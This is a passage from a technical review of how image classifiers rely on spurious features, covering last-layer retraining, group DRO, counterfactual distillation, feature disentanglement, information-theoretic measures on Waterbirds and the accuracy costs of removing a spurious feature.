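The best group DRO networks also gained almost nothing from a new last layer, so their last-layer weights were already close to optimal. Group DRO networks that had trained for too long did poorly on the worst group, but retraining the last layer with DFR largely fixed this. Long training had apparently moved weight onto the spurious features without erasing the core ones. This is strong evidence that, on these benchmarks, group DRO works mainly by changing the last layer's weights, even though it trains the whole network.

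### When the core features are missing

Waterbirds is an easy test of this position, because the networks can already recognise birds before they train on it. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer on a ResNet50 that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network that had trained on ImageNet-21k, which includes many of the same species as classes, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. A ResNet50 that started from random weights was not competitive. These results show that biased training preserves bird features, but they are weak evidence that it can create them.

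Kirichenko and colleagues removed this head start in a set of artificial images called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is harder to learn. Depending on the version, it is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always matches the label, while the top half matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, again depending on the version.

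At 100% correlation, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group in all three versions. A new last layer gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. At 99% and 95%, DFR came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the spurious feature in every version. The networks therefore failed to learn a usable core feature only when that feature was much harder than the spurious one and there were no minority examples. This resembles the case in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, where a network with too few minority examples relies entirely on the shortcut.

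Medical images are a harder test because they look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues studied chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung, where the spurious feature is the drain doctors insert to treat it. DFR often improved little on standard training. They infer that the last layer already weighted the features well. If so, any remaining weakness is in the features, and retraining the last layer can't fix it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

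### Why retraining the last layer works

In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training images. If so, developers could gain some robustness without any group labels. But Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) examined this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and concluded that most of the gain had come from better balance in the held-out images.

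Their first hypothesis was neural collapse, a tendency for the features of all training images in a class to converge on a single point. In a class where 95% of the images share a background, that point would mostly reflect the majority group. The features of held-out images don't collapse this way, so a last layer fitted to them might be less biased. But on four image and text datasets, the spread of the features stayed roughly constant after an early drop, even when training ran for more than three times the usual length.

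They then varied the group ratio (minority group size divided by majority group size) from 0.05 to 1, separately for the images that trained the network and the held-out images that trained the new last layer. To keep the comparison fair, the networks without retraining also trained on the held-out images. Retraining gave a significant gain only when the held-out images were better balanced than the training images, and it did harm when they were worse balanced.

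This narrows the third position but supports part of it. Fitting a new last layer doesn't make a network robust by itself, because the improvement comes from the balanced images. But a network trained on unbalanced images, with a last layer then refitted on balanced ones, scored about as well as a network trained entirely on balanced images. On Waterbirds and a dataset of online comments, the worst-group accuracies of the two approaches had a correlation above 0.9. The unbalanced training had done little damage to the features, although these networks had been pretrained on other data.

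Methods that appear to work without group labels can produce balance indirectly. Hill and colleagues point out that the earlier gain on Waterbirds came from retraining on part of the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Automatic feature reweighting, another such method, gives each held-out image $i$ a weight

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class. With $\gamma = 5$, a waterbird that the network recognised with probability 0.1 counts about 70 times as much as one it recognised with probability 0.95. Since the hard waterbirds are mostly those on land, the effect is similar to balancing the groups.

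Balancing the two classes also helps a little, and it needs only class labels. On Waterbirds, removing landbirds until the classes are equal in size raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the data. Hill and colleagues expect DFR, which balances the groups exactly, to be close to the upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels. But on one text dataset, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

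### Subtracting a known spurious component

A developer who has identified a spurious feature can also correct the network's output directly, without group labels or retraining. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with a method called SpuFix. They had already split a network's score $f_k(x)$ for class $k$ into components $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ and marked some of them as spurious, such as the one for bird feeders in the class "hummingbird". With $S_k$ for the spurious components of class $k$, the corrected score is

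$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}.$$

If the hummingbird score is 12 and the feeder component contributes 5 of that, SpuFix lowers the score to 7. If the component is negative, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged, so the absence of a feeder can still count against "hummingbird".

Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix on the adversarially trained ResNet50 in which they had found the components. It raised the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, their set of pictures that show only the spurious feature, from 0.630 to 0.763, and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They regard some of the extra errors as a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" the cropped test image often doesn't include the object, and the network had been relying on the surroundings.

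To transfer SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training images. On modern networks, the fix causes almost no loss of accuracy, but it also helps much less. ConvNeXt-L stayed at 84.8% accuracy while its AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819. VOLO-D5, a transformer, stayed at 87.1% while its AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.907. Most of the reliance on these features therefore remains. The test is also somewhat favourable to SpuFix, because they found many of the test pictures by searching for images in which the same components were strong.

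### Correction with eight images per group

The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments had plenty of held-out images from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when there are few. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images from each minority group.

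Five correction methods, including DFR and group DRO, were applied to the same biased networks, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most successful. CFKD uses an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the network must have responded to a spurious feature, and the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label.

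The table shows four of the nine versions. It gives the plain average accuracy over the four groups first and the worst group's accuracy second, both in percent. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small red square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. In Camelyon17, the spurious feature is the colour cast that distinguishes two hospitals' tissue images. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading sign of maturity.

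| Dataset | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| CelebA blond hair, two minority groups | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, one minority group | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

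DFR had almost no effect on Squares and CelebA, where its balanced set had only 32 images. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 22 points. The number of minority images seems to matter a lot, but the experiment's design also put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images from the training set, and they accept that this probably weakened DFR. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. Delzer and Bender also adjusted the existing last layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues discard it and fit a new one.

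CFKD reached 94.5% on the Squares network by adjusting only the last layer, so the features needed to solve the task were already present in a network that had scored 1.8% on its worst group. DFR also adjusted only the last layer, but it reached 52.1% on the same network because it lacked suitable images to reweight those features. These results, reported by Delzer and Bender, count against their own suggestion that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may separate better.

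CFKD relied on a teacher to get those images. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, and it evaluated four altered pictures for each original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. The comparison is not fully independent, because Bender helped develop CFKD. On the Camelyon17 version in the table, CFKD left the average unchanged and worsened the result for the worst group.

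Having few minority images also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and some of the models with the best validation scores did much worse on the test images. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer group labels by clustering heatmaps of the regions each network relied on. This worked almost perfectly on Squares, but on a version of CelebA with a watermark as the spurious feature, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. For blond hair and gender, they found no usable clusters.

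## Can an image be divided into a causal and a spurious part?

Any method that removes a spurious feature must first separate it from the core features. The Waterbirds dataset comes with outlines of the birds, but ordinary photographs have no such outlines. Researchers have tried to divide images by pixels, by the features a network computes, and by the information each part carries about the label.

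### Dividing the pixels

Chang and colleagues took their masks from human annotators, and Roder and Schweighofer from a detector trained on a few hundred marked images. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) get the masks from the classifier itself. They train a network in the standard way and compute a class activation map for each image, which scores every pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Then they blank out the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, and record the loss each time. The loss stays low while only unimportant pixels disappear, and the algorithm divides the image at the point where the loss starts to rise sharply, which is when the masking reaches the pixels the network relies on.

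This gives two pieces but doesn't show which one is the core. MaskTune, an earlier method, is based on the assumption that the pixels a network relies on are the spurious ones. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that whether this is true depends on the dataset. The network attended more to the bird on Waterbirds, but on Dominoes it attended more to the handwritten digit than to the car or truck below it. So they run their method twice, once under each assumption, and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images.

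The method then takes two images with different labels that the network classified with low loss, puts the core piece of one on the remainder of the other, and fills any gaps with the average colour. Like AutoBackSwap, it produces rare combinations such as waterbirds on land. It then retrains the last layer on the original and recombined images together. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds, and from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose surroundings correlate with the animal.

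Training uses no group labels, but choosing between the two assumptions does, so someone still had to identify the spurious feature, at least in the validation images.

On CelebA the gain was large (from 41.7% to 81.9%), but DFR reached 88.3%. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues explain that the volume of a person's hair also correlates with the label "blond". Volume is a property of the hair, so no mask can separate it from the colour. They call such cues spurious attributes and designed their method only for spurious parts.

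Texture, lighting and camera traces pose the same problem for masks, because even a perfect cut-out of the gull would include them. Masking can also leave information about the bird in the background, because the hole has the bird's shape.

### Separate streams inside the network

If one pixel can carry both kinds of cue, it may be better to divide the features the network computes than the pixels themselves. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, compared four networks built to do this. Each has a causal stream $c$, which should hold whatever defines the labelled object, and a spurious stream $s$ for everything else. Ness and colleagues count background, lighting, camera angle and lens distortion as part of $s$, so the division is meant to cover the cues that masks miss.

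A separation mechanism produces the two streams. The network CaaM learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, and multiplies the feature by that weight for $c$ and by one minus the weight for $s$. CausalAdv projects the features onto two sets of directions at right angles to each other. Neither mechanism determines which stream receives the bird. For that, the designers add an auxiliary loss, which gives the spurious stream a task of its own. CaaM uses $s$ to sort the training images into subsets with similar contexts. CausalAdv adds random noise $n$ to $s$ and trains both streams to predict the label $y$, on ordinary and adversarial images alike:

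$$L = \alpha\,\ell\big(f(c), y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(g(s+n), y\big).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the two streams' classifiers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each task.

The networks then try to cancel the influence of $s$ with a formula from causal inference, the back-door adjustment:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X, s)\,P(s).$$

For a picture of a gull, this means averaging the predictions the network would make in every context, weighted by how common each context is overall. No network can compute the full sum, so each design approximates it with noise or a limited set of contexts. The formula also assumes that $s$ contains only the context. If part of the gull ends up in $s$, the network averages that part away too.

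Ness and colleagues measured how far each network had separated its streams. Their score is one minus the distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero when two quantities are independent. Averaged over three datasets, the scores were 0.917 for CAMA, 0.819 for CausalAdv, 0.424 for DICE and 0.132 for CaaM, although all four designs have the same aim. (Whether better separation protects a network against adversarial examples is a different question.)

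A high score doesn't show that the division is correct, because an empty stream is independent of everything. CausalAdv's spurious stream held almost no information about the picture. A decoder trained to rebuild the picture from that stream did barely better than one given no information at all. CAMA had the highest score but classified only 35.1% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 83.6% for CaaM. CAMA also has a different architecture, so separation may not be the cause of its low accuracy.

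### The identifiability problem

Such networks need so much guidance because no method can learn from the data alone to separate the underlying factors of a dataset. Ness and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this by Locatello and colleagues. Designers therefore have to build further assumptions into the architecture, the loss or the choice of data.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose that one number $u$ describes the bird and another number $v$ describes the background, and that they are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Then

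$$u' = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v' = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent, follow the same curve, and describe every image just as completely. Each of them mixes the bird with the background, yet nothing in the images favours $u$ and $v$ over $u'$ and $v'$.

Class labels are of limited help on a biased dataset because they correlate with both the bird and the background. Images from several environments can distinguish the two if the environments differ enough, so the guarantee for BAG, the successor to Stable Feature Boosting, requires more environments than the background has dimensions. Interventions can also distinguish them, but Ness and colleagues point out that a full physical intervention would require photographing each class under every possible light and camera angle.

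The alternative is to assume which features are spurious. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, train an image generator that represents each picture as a set of separate concepts. A simple classifier then learns the labels from these concepts, and the method treats the concepts that contribute most to its confident predictions as spurious. A similar assumption failed for Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues on Waterbirds, where the network attended more to the bird, though with a different classifier.

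The chosen concepts supply a guessed spurious label for each image, such as "water" or "land". One branch of the network learns to predict the class and the other learns to predict the guessed label. Let $h_y$ be the features of the class branch, and let the columns of $B_a$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the spurious classifier reads. Before predicting the class, the network deletes those directions:

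$$\tilde h_y = (I - B_a B_a^{\top})\,h_y.$$

It treats the spurious branch in the same way, deleting the directions that the class predictor reads.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the two branches with random spurious labels and with the true ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Standard training | Random labels | Guessed labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
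| Waterbirds | 75.0 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA | 67.4 | 68.5 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.4 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |

With random labels, the two branches did little or no better than standard training, so the architecture contributes little without informative labels. On Waterbirds, the guessed labels gave about half the gain of the true ones. The full method, which also trains on a further set of inferred groups, reached 90.8%. On CelebA, the guesses were good overall, but in one of the four groups they matched the true gender for only 50.3% of the training images. In the usual numbering, that group is blond men, the rarest of the four.

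### Added noise as an instrument

Adding noise is an intervention that costs almost nothing. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, use it to look for the features that cause a prediction. They start from the information bottleneck, which trains a network to compress an image $X$ into a code $Z$ that keeps what is useful for predicting the label $Y$ and drops the rest:

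$$L_{\text{IB}} = -I(Z;Y) + \alpha\, I(Z;X).$$

The mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ is the number of bits $Z$ provides about $Y$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each bit the code keeps about the image. Compression alone doesn't remove a spurious feature, because the feature helps predict the training labels.

Hua and colleagues therefore add a causal model. An unobserved style $s$, such as the background or the colours, affects both the features $x$ and the prediction $y$. The noise $r$ serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it is unrelated to $s$ and affects $y$ only through $x$:

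$$x = w_{sx}s + w_{rx}r + u_x, \qquad y = w_{xy}x + w_{sy}s + u_y,$$

where the $w$ terms are the strengths of the effects and the $u$ terms are independent remainders. Suppose that $w_{sx}=1$, $w_{xy}=2$ and $w_{sy}=3$. A change of style that raises $x$ by 1 raises $y$ by 5, so an observer might put the effect of $x$ at 5. Noise that raises $x$ by 1 leaves the style alone and raises $y$ by 2, which is the true effect. With two draws of noise, $i$ and $j$, the style cancels out:

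$$w_{xy} = \frac{y_i - y_j}{x_i - x_j}.$$

The training adds a penalty, $\beta\sum_{i\neq j}\|w_i - w_j\|$, when different draws of noise give different estimates of the effect.

Hua and colleagues tested the method against adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it reached 35.9% accuracy under a 20-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 22.8% for the bottleneck without the causal penalty. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 92%. They acknowledge that a linear causal model can't describe a highly nonlinear network accurately.

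A more basic problem with using this method to divide an image is that $y$ in its causal model is the network's prediction. Noise inside a network can't change which bird was photographed, so the experiment measures how the prediction responds to the features, not whether those features determine the true label. A network that relied only on the lake could respond to the noise consistently and satisfy the penalty. Hua and colleagues also assume that style is non-robust and content is robust, but a non-robust feature need not be spurious. The gain in robustness may be real, but it is not evidence that the method has found the causal part of the image.

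### Dividing the information

A different question is how much each part contributes to predicting the label once somebody has made the division. Partial information decomposition answers it in bits. Write $F$ for the core feature (the foreground) and $B$ for the spurious one (the background). The information that they jointly carry about the label splits into four terms:

$$I(Y;F,B) = \text{Uni}(Y{:}B|F) + \text{Uni}(Y{:}F|B) + \text{Red}(Y{:}F,B) + \text{Syn}(Y{:}F,B).$$

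Unique information is available from only one feature, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. The exclusive-or rule that LaBonte and Muthukumar used is an example of synergy. The information a feature gives by itself is its unique part plus the redundant part, for example $I(Y;B) = \text{Uni}(Y{:}B|F) + \text{Red}(Y{:}F,B)$.

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one term needs its own definition. As *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains, the generally accepted axioms do not single one out. The definition used for spurious features comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*:

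$$\text{Uni}(Y{:}B|F) = \min_{Q \in \Delta_P} I_Q(Y;B \mid F).$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution, and $\Delta_P$ is the set of all joint distributions $Q$ that keep the relation between bird and label and the relation between background and label as they are in $P$. The way bird and background occur together may otherwise change. The background's unique information is the least it adds, under any $Q$ in $\Delta_P$, to what the bird already reveals about the label.

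Bertschinger and colleagues justify this by considering how useful the information is for making decisions. The background has unique information if, for some decision and some set of rewards, a person who sees only the background can expect to do better than one who sees only the bird. Whether such a decision exists depends only on the two relations that $\Delta_P$ holds fixed.

The definition also agrees with a theorem by the statistician Blackwell. The background has no unique information exactly when someone could randomly alter the bird feature, without seeing the label, to produce a variable that relates to the label just as the background does. *On extractable shared information* (2017) calls this requirement the Blackwell property.

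### The 80/90 example in bits

In the earlier example, the core feature matches the label in 80% of images and the spurious feature in 90%, with independent errors. The spurious feature carries $1 - H(0.1) = 0.531$ bits of information about the label and the core feature carries $1 - H(0.2) = 0.278$, where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $p$.

Flipping the spurious feature at random in one image out of eight gives a feature that matches the label in $0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 80\%$ of images, just like the core feature. For predicting the label, the core feature is therefore equivalent to a noisier version of the spurious one, so all 0.278 bits of its information are redundant and none are unique. The spurious feature carries those 0.278 bits plus 0.253 bits of unique information.

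The two features agree in 74% of images, and when they agree they are right 97.3% of the time. In the other 26%, the spurious feature is right 69.2% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the label is $0.74 \times 0.179 + 0.26 \times 0.890 = 0.364$ bits, so together the features provide $1 - 0.364 = 0.636$ bits.

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.278 |
| Unique to the spurious feature | 0.253 |
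| Unique to the core feature | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.105 |
| Total | 0.636 |

The core feature's zero unique information fits the best rule for that example, which is to follow the spurious feature and ignore the core one. But whether the core feature agrees with the spurious one shows how far to trust the answer, and this accounts for the 0.105 bits of synergy. These figures don't depend much on the choice of definition. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that their measure gives the largest unique information of any that depends only on the two pairwise relations, so every such measure must give zero for the core feature, which determines the other terms.

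The decomposition describes a single distribution, so it doesn't capture whether the relation between a feature and the label might change. In the example, all four terms stay the same in the reversed setting, because a feature that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. Yet a model trained in the usual setting fails there. The arithmetic would also be equally valid if the names "core" and "spurious" were swapped, and the core would then have 0.253 unique bits.

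### Measuring Waterbirds in bits

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose the background's unique information as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. They acknowledge that someone must first identify the core and spurious features, which isn't always straightforward. They prove that the measure can't rise when the core set grows or when the spurious set shrinks. An annotator who drew wider masks around the birds would move some of the surroundings into the core, and could therefore lower the measured spuriousness of the same photographs.

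Photographs have far too many possible values for a direct calculation. Halder and colleagues use each image's mask to separate the bird from the background. For each part, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, and cluster the pictures by their compressed codes. They then count how often each combination of bird cluster, background cluster and label occurs, and use those counts to solve the minimisation.

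They applied this to four versions of Waterbirds and also trained a ResNet50 on each. One version is the usual unbalanced dataset, and another has equal groups. In the other two, every background mixes land and water, one by adding the two pictures together and the other by joining half of each.

| Version | Unique to background | Unique to bird | Redundant | Synergistic | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
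| Unbalanced | 0.1669 | 0.0000 | 0.0057 | 0.0184 | 29.8% |
| Balanced groups | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | 0.0026 | 0.0233 | 86.6% |
| Backgrounds added | 0.0001 | 0.0053 | 0.0004 | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Backgrounds joined | 0.0001 | 0.0055 | 0.0002 | 0.0140 | 93.0% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by more than 50 points when the background's unique information almost disappears. Halder and colleagues conclude that networks rely on the background because it has more unique information.

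However, the absolute figures are hard to accept. On the balanced version, the four terms add up to only 0.035 bits. A network that is right at least 86.6% of the time in every group must extract at least 0.43 bits from the images, so the clusters have lost more than nine tenths of the information.

The compressed features have also lost information unevenly. With the usual Waterbirds proportions, the type of background carries about 0.54 bits of information about the label, but the estimate for the background is 0.17. The species determines the label, so a clear picture of the bird should remove all 0.78 bits of uncertainty about it, but the estimate for the bird is under 0.01. If the bird determines the label, the background's true unique information is zero by definition. The estimated 0.167 bits then measure what survives compression by an autoencoder, which isn't trained specifically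 to keep the details that distinguish a gull from a crow. The estimate may still be a useful guide to which feature is easier to learn, which would explain why it tracks worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't show that the background is more informative than the bird.

The Dominoes results raise a similar doubt. In one balanced version, the digits still had 0.246 bits of unique information, although they should provide almost no information about the label if the four groups are equally large. Halder and colleagues warn that a small change in the dataset can greatly affect the values.

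Their activation maps show the unbalanced network concentrating on the background, which also seems to contradict Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' finding that a network trained in the standard way concentrates on the bird. The two networks had very different worst-group accuracies, 29.8% and 70.8%, so they may have learned to rely on different parts of the image.

### What would show that a division is right

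An image can be divided correctly into causal and spurious parts only for a particular label. In a photograph of a gull on a lake, the gull is the causal part if the label is the bird, and the lake is the causal part if the label is the habitat. Once the label is fixed, the most direct test is to change one part and check whether the true label changes. If the label is "waterbird", it should stay the same when the lake is replaced but change when the gull is replaced with a crow. The teacher in counterfactual knowledge distillation makes this judgement one image at a time. For a medical scan, the true label should come from another source, such as a biopsy, because a doctor reading the scan might use the same misleading cue as the network.

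Developers can also test for leakage by training a second classifier to predict the background from the supposed core part. They should do this within one class at a time, because across all of Waterbirds even a perfect cut-out of the bird predicts the background 95% of the time. Among waterbirds alone, a classifier given a clean core part should do no better than always guessing "water". For the same reason, full independence between the two streams is the wrong target on a biased dataset, although the separation score of Ness and colleagues rewards it.

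A clean split can still miss a cue that nobody tested for, such as the lighting or the camera. To find such cues, the developer needs images from conditions that weren't used to choose the split, and should check that the core part predicts the label as well on these images as it did before. If it doesn't, either the core part still contains an unstable feature or the core features themselves look different under the new conditions, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

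## Does removal cost accuracy when the spurious feature adds no information?

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature adds no information. Suppose a developer has correctly separated an image's core features from its spurious ones, and the core features determine the label, as a clear picture of a bird determines its species. A classifier could then in principle be perfect without using the background. But some removal methods damage the core features too. Removal can also lower accuracy when training examples are scarce, because it changes how the model generalises to images unlike those it trained on.

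### The cost of hiding the background

Gradient reversal and similar methods try to make a network's features independent of the background. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this independence forces a minimum number of errors. They were studying fairness, where the attribute to hide is something like gender, but the proof works for any attribute with two values.

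Let $p_{\text{water}}$ be the share of birds on water that are waterbirds, and $p_{\text{land}}$ the share of birds on land that are. These are the base rates. If the features are independent of the background, so are the predictions, and the classifier must answer "waterbird" at the same rate $r$ on both backgrounds. On water, that rate differs from the true one by $|p_{\text{water}} - r|$, so at least that share of the answers must be wrong. The same reasoning applies on land, and adding the two error rates gives

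$$\text{Err}_{\text{water}} + \text{Err}_{\text{land}} \;\ge\; |p_{\text{water}} - r| + |r - p_{\text{land}}| \;\ge\; |p_{\text{water}} - p_{\text{land}}|.$$

With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and a 95/5 split, waterbirds make up 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land. If a classifier must predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, its error rates on the two sum to at least 0.9, so at least one of them is 45% or higher. Clearer pictures don't help, because even a network that could recognise every bird would have to misclassify nearly half of them to keep the prediction rates equal.

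The real Waterbirds training set has far more landbirds than waterbirds. Waterbirds appear in about 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 2% of those with land backgrounds, so if a classifier's predictions are independent of the background, its error rates on the two backgrounds must sum to at least about 0.84. Since three quarters of the images are on land, such a classifier makes the fewest errors by almost never predicting "waterbird". Its average accuracy on data with these proportions can't exceed about 78%, while always predicting "landbird" scores 77%. Group DRO and DFR both keep average accuracy above 93% on Waterbirds, so their predictions cannot be independent of the background.

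Cutting the background out of the picture doesn't cause this loss of accuracy. A classifier that receives only the bird's pixels may still predict "waterbird" more often for pictures taken on water, because more of the birds there are waterbirds. The bound applies only when the developer also requires the features or predictions to be statistically independent of the background.

Requiring only partial independence from the background lowers the minimum error. If the classifier's rates of answering "waterbird" on the two backgrounds differ by $\Delta$, its error rates on those backgrounds must sum to at least $|p_{\text{water}} - p_{\text{land}}| - \Delta$. In the 95/5 example, a classifier with $\Delta = 0.9$ can be perfect, but with $\Delta = 0.6$ the sum must be at least 0.3.

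Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census records by predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained a second network to guess gender from the first network's features, and penalised the first network when its features made this easy.

| Weight of the penalty | Difference between the groups' positive rates | Sum of the groups' error rates |
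|---|---|---|
| none | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Errors rose as the predictions became less dependent on gender, which agrees with the theorem. But the theorem requires a sum of only 0.169 in the last row, less than half the observed figure. Most of the increase in errors also came between the last two rows, where the predictions hardly became more equal. The penalty may have been too strong and damaged the features in ways that independence did not require.

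### Independence within each class

A developer can avoid the bound by requiring independence only among images with the same label. The features of waterbirds should then look the same on water as on land, and likewise for landbirds:

$$\Phi(X) \perp \text{background} \mid Y.$$

Fairness researchers call the corresponding condition on predictions equalized odds. A perfect classifier satisfies it, because it labels 100% of waterbirds and 0% of landbirds "waterbird" on either background. The condition therefore forces no errors, and the overall rate of "waterbird" predictions can still differ between backgrounds as much as the base rates do. In gradient reversal, for example, the developer could apply this condition by giving the true label to the head that predicts the background. Features that reveal only the type of bird would then not help that head, so training would not push the network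 to remove them.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses equal error rates in both groups, another condition that a perfect classifier can satisfy.

An imperfect classifier may still lose accuracy by ignoring the background. Suppose it classifies 90% of each type of bird correctly on each background, which satisfies equalized odds. If waterbirds make up 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land, its "waterbird" predictions are right 99% of the time on water but only 32% of the time on land. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that an imperfect classifier can't have both equalized odds and equally reliable predictions when base rates differ. A classifier that used the background could require stronger evidence before predicting "waterbird" on land. This is again the case of noisy core features, where the background adds information.

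### A regression with one training example

Khani and Liang constructed a case in which removal raises the error although the core features are noiseless and remain intact. The task is to predict a number from two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The true rule is

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2,$$

and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$ for some fixed number $\alpha$. Anyone who knows $z_1$ and $z_2$ can calculate $s$, so it adds no information.

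The training set has one example, with $z = [1, 0]$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier work had shown that gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

The core model has weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Fitting the example requires $\theta_1 = 2$, and the smallest choice for the other weight is $\theta_2 = 0$. The model therefore predicts $2z_1$, and the sum of its squared weights is 4.

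The full model also has a weight $w$ on $s$, so it only needs $\theta_1 + w = 2$. Splitting the total equally, with $\theta_1 = w = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, brings the sum of squares down to 2. Its prediction is

$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

The core model thus behaves as if its weights were $[2, 0]$, and the full model as if they were $[2, \alpha]$. The true weights are $[2, 2]$. On a new example, the core model's error is $2z_2$ and the full model's is $(2-\alpha)z_2$, so removing $s$ increases the size of the error whenever

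$$|\alpha - 2| < 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0 < \alpha < 4.$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the full model is exactly right about $z_2$, but at $\alpha = -1$, its error is 1.5 times the core model's. Because $z_2$ never varied in training, the training example gives no evidence about its effect, and each model uses a default. The core model's default is zero, while the full model's depends on how $s$ varies with $z_2$, which may or may not resemble how $y$ does.

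### The general condition

With more features, let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights for the label, $\beta^\star$ the weights that produce the spurious feature, and $\Pi$ the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover. The full model puts the weight

$$w = \frac{\theta^{\star\top}\Pi\beta^\star}{1+\beta^{\star\top}\Pi\beta^\star}$$

on the spurious feature. Both models are exactly right in the directions that training covers and differ only in the others.

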